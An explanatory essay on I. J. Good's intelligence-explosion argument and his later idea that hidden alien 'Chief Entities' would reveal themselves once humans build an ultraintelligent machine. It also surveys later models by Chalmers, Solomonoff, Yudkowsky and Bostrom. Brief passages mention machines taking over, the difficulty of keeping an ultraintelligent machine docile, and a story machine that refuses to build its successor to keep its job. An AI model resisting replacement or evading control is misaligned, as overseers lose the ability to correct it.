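# Whether an ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion, and whether it would bring contact with other civilisations

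## I. J. Good's two predictions and the ideas behind them

Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician who made two connected predictions about machines cleverer than people. His best-known statement of the first is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he wrote that such a machine would design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He made the second in *The Chief Entities*, a 1980 magazine article. Good supposed that older extraterrestrial civilisations already watch the Earth in secret, and he predicted that they would have to announce themselves soon after we built an ultraintelligent machine.

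Good came to thinking machines through codebreaking. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and that May joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing headed the section working on the German naval Enigma cipher. Good did much of the section's statistics and later used Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers, against another German cipher. He told the statistician David Banks, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), that he and Turing had talked at Bletchley about machine intelligence and automatic chess. After the war he lectured at Manchester, then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the University of St Andrews' *Irving John Good*. He then held posts at a naval laboratory, an American defence institute and Oxford, and was a professor at Virginia Tech from 1967 until he retired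 in 1994. Virginia Tech's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2009), names him as a founder of modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features a thinking computer and an unseen alien civilisation.

Good's Bayesian outlook shows in how he worded his forecasts. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he described this and his other conclusions as mainly his own opinions. In 1980 he was still inclined to expect one before the century's end. No one built one in that time, which counts against his timing. It doesn't refute his two predictions, because they are conditional and concern what happens once such a machine exists.

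The second prediction depends on the first. Good called the watchers the Chief Entities and left open whether they were living beings, machines or something between the two. They can leave us alone while we are weak, but a people with an ultraintelligent machine might become, in Good's word, "obstreperous". That danger would force the watchers into disclosure, a deliberate and unmistakable announcement that they exist. A machine that only did human work more cheaply would hardly worry them. An intelligence explosion would, because our abilities would rise too fast for them to wait safely. Good did not make this link explicit, but without it the watchers have little reason to act at that point.

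Good also relies on the intelligence explosion earlier in the same article, where he assumes that civilisations far older than ours built ultraintelligent machines long ago and, within a thousand years of doing so, had technology we could not imagine. If machines do not improve explosively, the civilisations he thought were watching us would have less power than he supposed, and would lack the motive he gave them for contacting us. His prediction of an explosion does not depend on his prediction of contact. An intelligence explosion could happen in a galaxy where we were alone, and nothing astronomers learn about other civilisations can settle whether it will.

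### What counts as an ultraintelligent machine

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1980, he defined it as "one that can do every intellectual feat better than any man". Under both definitions, the machine must outperform the best human in every intellectual field, so a program that outdid all mathematicians but could not follow a conversation would not qualify.

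Good's 1965 machine has to be far better than the best person, while his 1980 machine only has to be better, by however little. It is easy to believe that a machine far better than every human engineer would produce far better designs. But if the machine is only slightly better than the best engineer, its first design may be only slightly better than what people would have produced anyway, and an explosion then depends on whether small gains build on one another.

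"Human-level AI" is a lower bar than ultraintelligence. The phrase usually means a system about as capable as a person, which need not beat the best person at anything. In August 1962 the computing expert B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would not be economical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. If that guess is right, human-level AI is a brief stage and it hardly matters which of the two a forecaster names, but it matters a good deal if the step between them turns out to be long or expensive.

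Later authors mostly write "superintelligence", and they do not always measure it against the same thing. Good compared his machine with any one man. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading fairly quickly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. That is a much higher standard, because communities do most research. A single machine could outdo each individual scientist and still produce less than all of them together, at least until its owners ran many copies.

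### Self-improvement and explosion

The process behind Good's first prediction is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, and the improved system then does the next round of work. In ordinary progress, by contrast, tools improve but the people using them stay much the same.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that comes about in this way. It is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, and a little arithmetic shows why it is not the only one. Suppose that each machine is better than the last by the same amount, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. Suppose also that every later machine needs half as long as the one before. The designs then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and since

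1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

any number of generations fits into two years. (No physical process could keep this up for ever, so something would have to slow it in the end, but a great deal could happen first.) Now let every design take a full year, because each improvement is harder to find and the better designer only just makes up for it. The machines still improve themselves, at a steady and unexciting rate. And if the difficulty outruns the designers, so that every design takes twice as long as the last, the tenth one takes 512 years. The loop is the same in all these cases. Whether it explodes depends on a race between the growing skill of the designers and the growing difficulty of the next step, and the argument over Good's first prediction is largely an argument about that race.

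Good's use of "explosion" shifted slightly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter he wrote before he had the word "ultraintelligent", he predicted an "explosive development" in science and explained in a note that he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. By 1965 he was applying the idea to intelligence itself. Either explosion could happen without the other. Machines might become much cleverer while slow experiments held back science, or many machines that were no longer getting cleverer might make discoveries very quickly.

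### The silent galaxy and the zoo

Good's second prediction starts from the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of other civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch where everybody was.

The galaxy's size and age make the puzzle harder to dismiss. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across (Good, writing in 1980, used 80,000), so light or a radio signal takes about 100,000 years to cross it. A spacecraft travelling at one hundredth of the speed of light would take ten million years, which is less than a thousandth of the age of the galaxy's oldest stars, about 13 billion years. A civilisation that began to spread even slightly early on this scale would have had time to reach every part of the galaxy. The galaxy also seems to have many places where a civilisation could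 begin. Good cited an estimate of at least a billion planetary systems, at a time when astronomers had almost no direct evidence of planets around other stars, and they have since found thousands of such planets.

Age matters for a second reason, which is the one Good used. Humans have had radio for little more than a century. If other technological civilisations arose at scattered moments over billions of years, it would be a remarkable coincidence for any of them to have reached our level within even a million years of us. Nearly all that reached it would have done so many millions of years ago. On this reasoning, we should expect other civilisations to be either absent or much older than ours.

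One answer to the paradox is that no other civilisations exist. Another is that they arise but destroy themselves or never travel. A third, the zoo hypothesis, is that they know of us and deliberately leave us alone, in which case their silence is not evidence that they don't exist. The astronomer John Ball named the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), where he suggested that extraterrestrials might have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo.

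Versions of the zoo hypothesis differ over why other civilisations would watch us without making contact. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) recounts two that the scientist and novelist David Brin discussed in 1983. In one, the watchers wait until a species is mature enough to join a galactic club. In the other, they leave young planets alone while intelligence develops there. Scientists still discuss the idea, and Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch asked in the title of a *Nature Astronomy* paper whether the explanation for the silence is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing".

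Good's version resembles the club, but its members would admit us, or at least speak to us, because we had built something that could make us a nuisance, not because we had behaved well. A zoo hypothesis that leaves the timing of contact to the keepers is compatible with any length of silence. Good tied contact to an event on Earth that people would presumably notice, so a long silence after that event would count against his version. However, "soon" is vague, and he never said how long after the machine we should expect to wait.

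### The order of the texts

The dates of Good's papers do not support the idea that he worked out his views on machines first and added speculation about aliens later in life. Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), which numbers his papers and cross-references them, gives the following sequence.

| Date | Text | Where it appeared | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | "Speculations on perceptrons and other automata" | IBM research report | Machines |
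| 1962 | "The social implications of artificial intelligence" | *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited | Machines |
| May 1964 | "The human preserve" | Symposium on extraterrestrial life; in print 1964 and 1965 | Extraterrestrial life |
| 1965 | "Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine" | *Advances in Computers* | Machines |
| June 1965 | "Life outside the earth" | *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine | Extraterrestrial life |
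| 1968 | "The Cosmic Club" | *Context* | Extraterrestrial life |
| April 1969 | "The chief entities" | *Theoria to Theory* | Extraterrestrial life |
| 1980 | "The chief entities", shortened | *Cosmic Search* | Extraterrestrial life |

Of Good's two ideas, the one about machines goes back further. In his 1962 chapter, he traced the idea of an "explosive" development of science to the IBM report and, before that, to his own 1951 book review. The IBM report came out of a few weeks he spent consulting for the company, when he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the ultraintelligence paper.

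Good wrote about both subjects from 1962. The anthology that contains the chapter on artificial intelligence also has a two-page note by him on interstellar communication. He drafted the ultraintelligence paper in April 1963, after giving talks on the subject the previous October and January, and amended it in May 1964, the month of the symposium for which he wrote "The human preserve". Comparing brains with computers in the paper, Good remarks that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being and that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, and he cites "The human preserve" for the second remark. So when the most famous statement of the intelligence explosion went to press, Good had already written on extraterrestrial life and thought the two subjects close enough to cite his work on one in a paper on the other.

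Good's list cross-references his essays on extraterrestrial life from 1964, 1965, 1968 and 1969. According to a note in *Cosmic Search*, the 1980 article is a revision of the 1969 one, and the original version appeared in *The Listener* in 1965. The title of "The human preserve" suggests that Good was thinking of humanity as living on a reserve nine years before Ball's paper named the zoo hypothesis. The prediction of disclosure can't safely be dated to 1964 or 1965, because Good revised the essay at least twice and the sentence in which the Chief Entities are forced to announce themselves is, in its present wording, from 1980.

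Good lived for nearly thirty years after that, and may not have held to all of it. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant from 1980 and a close friend until his death, told the film-maker James Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She was speaking from memory and wanted to look through his papers before saying more. It is unclear from her remark whether he had come to doubt that the explosion would happen or only that it would benefit us.

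## Good's argument that better machines would follow without limit of human skill

Good set out his argument for an intelligence explosion three times between 1959 and 1965. Later writers nearly always quote the last version, which fills one paragraph. The earlier two contain some doubts, as well as reasons that he did not repeat in the last.

### The 1959 report and the "critical size"

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is based on a lecture that Good gave to IBM researchers the previous December. Most of it concerns nerve cells and the Perceptron, and the argument for an explosion appears only on the last page. Once somebody has a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can use it to design a better one. At that point, Good wrote, an "explosion" will "clearly" occur. People will hand every problem of science and technology to the machines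 and will no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to happen quickly. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near a "critical size". He did not explain the phrase, which in nuclear physics means the size at which a lump of fuel can sustain a chain reaction. He seems to have had something similar in mind, with a brain doing very little until it passes a threshold and a great deal after that. The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would then be very short. Good therefore considered research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because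 it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

This was his only reason in 1959 for expecting a short transition, and it has not held up well, because computers far short of ultraintelligence have turned out to be very useful. Good allowed for this in 1962, when he wrote that machines with a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory might be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and would almost certainly transform research and trade. There may still be a threshold where a machine can do a designer's whole job, since until then every round of improvement has to wait for a person. But machines just below that threshold could also be very useful.

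Another idea in the lecture bears on self-improvement, although Good did not connect it with the explosion. By his definition, an organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II, and the organisation can learn to improve that too, "and so on". To learn this way, a machine must be able to recognise an improvement when it makes one, which Good saw as a difficulty. If its task is to sort points into clusters, a statistician can supply a formula for how well it has separated them. For most other tasks no such formula was available, and Good could only suggest that the machine should favour simple hypotheses. A machine designing its successor faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because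 it has to judge which of two designs will be cleverer.

### From a lizard to Newton

In the 1962 chapter, Good added an argument about cost. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to produce a baby Newton or better. Its makers would educate it, explain how they had built it, and then set it to work on a successor that was larger and much cheaper for its size.

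Teaching the machine its own construction is a sensible step that Good left out of the 1965 version. Like people, a machine could be intelligent without understanding how its intelligence works, but its makers could give it the plans.

The argument from evolution is weaker. It uses the time that natural selection needed as a measure of how much work an engineer would have to do. Selection may have got from an ape's brain to ours with few changes, but finding those changes could still be very difficult. And evolution has produced nothing cleverer than the cleverest people, so its history cannot show how much work the next step up would take.

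Good considered whether intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he thought other explanations more acceptable. Neurons might not be able to get any smaller without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head might make us top-heavy. Neither limit would apply to a machine in a building. He called it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he said, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling for machines.

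An associate editor of the anthology disagreed in a bracketed note after the text, writing that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. The example is poor, since the most likely reason for their failure is that there was nothing to find. But the editor is right that a problem can be hard for reasons that more intelligence does not remove. Good's reply to the idea of a ceiling addresses only how clever a machine can be, not how much its cleverness can achieve.

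### What the machine would be worth, and how it might work

Good began the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He expected the machine to be extremely expensive, so he tried to estimate what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes (£100 million) to build it. On these figures the machine would be worth a thousand million times that sum, so even a minute chance of success would justify the cost.

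The sum is partly a joke, and Good qualified it heavily. He wrote that the machine would be worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", because it might either give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant. We therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to build the machine, since a small chance of an enormous gain doesn't justify spending £100 million if there is a comparable chance of an enormous loss.

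Good replied to Bowden that an ultraintelligent machine might cost only twice as much as a machine with ordinary human ability. This was a more cautious guess than the one he made in 1962, that the step from a baby to a baby Newton would cost a small percentage extra. He offered no calculation for either figure.

Most of the paper concerns how such a machine might work. Good thought it would need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of simple units working at once, and assumed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network. He based his theory of how the network would think on Hebb's proposal that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another and fire together. Good modified this theory by adding subassemblies, smaller parts of an assembly that stay active for some seconds after it stops firing. They slightly excite other assemblies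 that share neurons with them, and so influence which one fires next. Good suggested that a statement's meaning for a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves active.

Good thought that storing meanings instead of words would save a great deal of room. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored each wording separately would need a hundred times as many entries. To link one proposition with another, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links instead of a single link.

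The argument for an explosion does not depend on this theory, because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. The theory matters more for how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine. He believed that a suitable network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its builders could make a mind without fully understanding it or first solving all the problems of semantics. His microminiature radio links between artificial neurons came to nothing, but the most capable AI systems today are very large neural networks, and their makers train them partly by reinforcement.

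Good wrote that the designers of a machine built this way would have to find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. If the ultraintelligent machine's successor is also a trained network, the machine will presumably have to run experiments too, each of which would take time and equipment.

### The 1965 passage, premise by premise

Good makes the argument for the explosion in two sentences of the paper and draws a consequence from it in a third. His reasoning, separated into steps, is as follows.

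1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

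The opening statement is a definition, so nobody can dispute it, though one can doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. It is also hard to deny that designing machines takes intellect. But the phrase "even better machines" is unclear, because Good did not say what they would be better than. The definition implies only that the machine could design better machines than any person could. To conclude that it could improve on itself, we have to add that people designed it. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers have managed, and it surpasses them at design, then it can presumably design a machine better than itself.

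Even then the argument has a gap, because a whole team will have designed the first machine, and a machine could outdo each member without outdoing the team. Good had partly answered this in the 1962 chapter by arguing that machines could exchange information so fast that several would act as one, whereas a human committee has to rely on speech. With enough machines, it no longer matters whether one machine can outdo a whole profession, though someone has to pay for them.

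If we grant all this, the same reasoning applies to every later generation. The second machine is better at design than the first, so it can improve on the first machine's best effort. The series ends only if some machine reaches the best design that is physically possible. Good's argument therefore establishes that human skill doesn't limit how good machines can become, because people no longer have to do the designing after the first one.

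But a series that always rises may not rise very far. Suppose the best human designer scores 100 for ability and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 200. It designs a machine that scores 220, and the next two score 230 and 235, with the gain continuing to halve each time. Every machine designs a better one, so the series never ends, but no machine reaches 240. Nothing in the 1965 passage rules this out. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast, which the philosopher David Chalmers later made a separate premise.

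In this example, human intelligence is "left far behind", as Good wrote it would be. But this would be true even without an intelligence explosion, as soon as the first ultraintelligent machine existed, because Good defined the machine as one that far surpasses us.

Good also gave no reason in the passage for thinking that the steps would be quick. The Singularity Institute, an American research group that studied the risks of AI, added the word "quickly" in a later restatement of his argument. Most readers probably assume it anyway, since "explosion" suggests speed. But speed is a separate claim, because the definition covers only how well the machine performs at intellectual work and leaves open how long it takes to design, build and teach another one.

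The passage also assumes that design skill is what limits progress. Good's own figures give some reason to doubt this. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion, and that nobody would provide anything like that sum. So in 1965 he saw lack of money as an obstacle at least as serious as ignorance. A better designer could bring the price down, and in 1962 Good had expected the machine's first task to be a more economical design. But the machine would still need factories, materials and working models to test. How much extra progress comes from extra design effort is an empirical question, which later authors express in terms of the returns to research.

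Finally, a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. His reply covers a machine that wants to survive but not one that wants to stay as it is, although the owners of such a machine could switch to another.

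Good was far more confident about the explosion than about anything leading up to it. He wrote "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1962 and 1965, but hedged on the cost, date and design. His confidence would make sense if he thought the explosion followed logically from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but only the steps up to "could design even better machines" come close to following from it. The rest depends on how hard it is to improve a machine that is already very good, and Good had no evidence on that because no such machine existed.

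### The docile machine

The proviso about docility applies only to the claim that people need not invent anything else, because a disobedient machine could cause the explosion just as well. Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso, which makes Good sound much more cheerful than he was.

Good did not claim to know how to control an ultraintelligent machine. He hoped that the machine would tell us. This is an odd condition, because a machine that will answer that question honestly is already under a good deal of control. Its makers must therefore use only human skill to make it docile enough to answer, and can then ask it for help with the rest. In the 1959 report Good wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and in 1962 he wrote of machines that were "properly 'motivated'", but he did not explain in any of the three texts how to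 do this.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge objected that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's "tool". His criticism is fair to the famous passage, which mentions the danger in only half a sentence, but less fair to Good's work as a whole. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

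### The dates

Good gave dates for his predictions, so they can be checked. In the 1959 report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if people managed it within the next century at all. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion, as a reason to doubt an early date. His reasons to expect one were that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers can choose what to try, while evolution is blind and wasteful.

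In 1962 Good predicted that the machine would arrive in 1978. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, reports his cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. By 1965 he said only that the machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he still expected it within a few decades.

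All of these forecasts were too early. The meaning of a "really useful" brain is debatable, but Good thought a machine would become useful only near the critical size, and by his understanding no machine of 1989 was close to that. The 1965 forecast is the easiest to excuse, because he called the outcome only slightly more likely than not, and forecasts made with that confidence should be wrong nearly half the time. He was also early about hardware, writing in 1965 that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. Processors reached that speed in about 2000.

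Other people in the field were more cautious than Good. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, surveyed 67 computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all of them thought that computers with human-level ability were more than twenty years away, and many thought they were at least fifty years away. Good expected a machine that surpassed human ability, and he expected it sooner. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

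The missed dates suggest that Good misjudged how difficult the work would be. His guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level ability relied on the same judgement, and he gave even less reason for it than for the dates.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good did change his mind, as Pendleton remembered, and he wrote about it in a biography of himself. The Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, asked him for the biography in 1998, when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote it in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quoted his old opening sentence about the survival of man, explained that those were his words during the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that "we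 cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he called us lemmings.

Good seems to have still believed in the intelligence explosion, since machines could hardly take over unless they had become very powerful, but he no longer hoped that it would turn out well. He had already written of extermination nearly forty years before, but now he had also lost his confidence in the politics. In the 1962 chapter he had wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and had imagined that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. By 1998 he expected the rivalry between countries to prevent anyone from stopping in time.

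## The case for a fast explosion

Good's argument shows that machines could keep improving after people stopped designing them, but not that they would improve by much, or quickly. Later authors have tried to establish both points, mostly by asking what each improvement requires and how much it helps with the next.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers distinguished three grades of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, but it need not far surpass that person, as an ultraintelligent machine must under Good's 1965 definition. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI will come before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. By "before long" he meant within centuries,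 and by "soon" he meant within decades, although he thought it reasonable to expect each of the later steps to take only years.

Chalmers expected AI because the brain is a physical mechanism, which people should eventually be able to copy in software, and because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Whether AI+ soon follows depends on how people build the AI. If they write a program or use a learning algorithm, they can improve the program or train the system for longer, which should produce something cleverer than a person. An exact copy of a human brain would be an exception, because copying the brain more accurately would not make it cleverer. Good had only guessed that the step from AI to AI+ would be cheap, whereas Chalmers gave a reason to think it is short, though he could not say how short.

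The explosion itself is the step from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers supplied the premise for it that Good left out. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. If the thesis is true, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself. That machine can do the same, and the forty-ninth in the series is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the endless series raises intelligence by only about 21% in total.

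Chalmers thought that attacking this thesis was perhaps an opponent's most promising line. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it. His own defence of the thesis was brief. He wrote that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design, and gave the example of Turing, who helped to produce the computer, while an average person produces nothing comparable. The example suggests that a better designer can matter enormously, but Turing and the average person faced the same problems. Each machine in Chalmers's series faces a harder problem than its predecessor did, because the predecessor has already made the easier improvements.

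The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence, since gains that are proportionate on one scale shrink on another. Chalmers accepted this and required only a scale that agrees reasonably well with our intuitive judgements. He also showed that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and is connected to other abilities we care about. If programming ability exploded while skill at science or diplomacy barely changed, there would still be an explosion, but it would matter much less.

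Each of Chalmers's steps holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War, accidents and shortages of energy or money could do this. People might also ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation or active prevention was more likely than a disaster to stop an explosion. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build the machine first.

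### Shrinking doubling times

None of this requires the steps to be fast. Chalmers addressed speed separately with the "speed explosion", in which machines of unchanging ability think faster and faster. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had worked out the mathematics 25 years earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing power halved about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. If AIs working as researchers doubled the size of that community, he reasoned, costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run still more of them.

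He wrote this as a pair of equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, including machines, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let *R* be yearly spending on AI researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The upper equation means that a given budget adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and the lower one means that computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. The constant, (ln 2)/4, makes *x* double every four years while *c* stays at 1. With any spending at all, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 4½ years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21 years if it is 0.01, so with a hundredth of the budget the explosion takes less than five times as long.

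Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes *R* equal to 0.1 and puts the "infinity point" 11 years later. He knew the equations would fail before then, but he thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a community of constant size would go on halving the cost of computing every four years, which means that no halving takes more work than the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord finds the model instructive, but points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that real chipmakers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up their rate of progress. Solomonoff also admitted that past progress had required radically new technologies, such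 as the transistor, and that he was taking future ones on faith.

### Reinvesting intelligence

Solomonoff's equations account for machines becoming cheaper and more numerous, but not for their becoming cleverer. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that possibility at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) centres on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking a machine can do after using its thinking to get itself faster hardware or better algorithms.

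Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor shows that the speed of a feedback process depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round returns, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI.

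He then argued that if most problems take exponentially more computing for each further gain, a machine that puts *w* units of work into improving itself might get back only log *w* units. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base 2, it gets back 9.97 units. If it adds those to the original effort and tries again, it gets 9.98, so its progress stops almost at once. A return slightly above 1 would resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries. AI would then speed up growth gradually, a view that Yudkowsky tentatively attributed to the economist Robin Hanson.

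Yudkowsky expected a much higher return, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If substantial gains in intelligence grew exponentially harder, he argued, the later interval should have been far longer. He also pointed out that humans gained all the benefits of farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their brains' basic algorithms. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own equivalents of these, so it should advance much faster than human societies have.

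The comparison between intervals is better than Good's 1962 argument from evolution because it concerns how the difficulty changed from one step to the next, not just the total time. Yudkowsky still called his short version "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of how strong natural selection was, since a species that already has language may gain more from a little extra intelligence and so be selected for it more strongly. Yudkowsky also discusses a possible bias, since only a species whose ancestors made these steps would be here to study them.

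His point about brains is stronger, since it does not depend on the history of evolution. No human generation has been able to redesign its own brain, so the steady growth of the economy is weak evidence about what would happen if researchers could redesign theirs. But his point does not show how much they would gain by doing so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler model in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but after a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance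 stays constant, and faster still when recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the increases in effort and recalcitrance cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year.

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well be low around the human level. If researchers lacked only one crucial insight, they could find, once they had it, that the world already contained enough computers to run many copies of their system, and that the system could quickly absorb a whole library of human writing. These are reasons to take a sudden jump seriously. The equation adds little to them, because using it requires knowing how much research each further improvement takes, and nobody can measure that in advance.

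### Software alone

The most detailed recent version of the argument centres on that quantity. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that the supply of chips does not grow, so any improvement must come from software, which in their sense includes a system's design, training methods and data, and the tools around it. This avoids the old objection that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for people to build chip factories.

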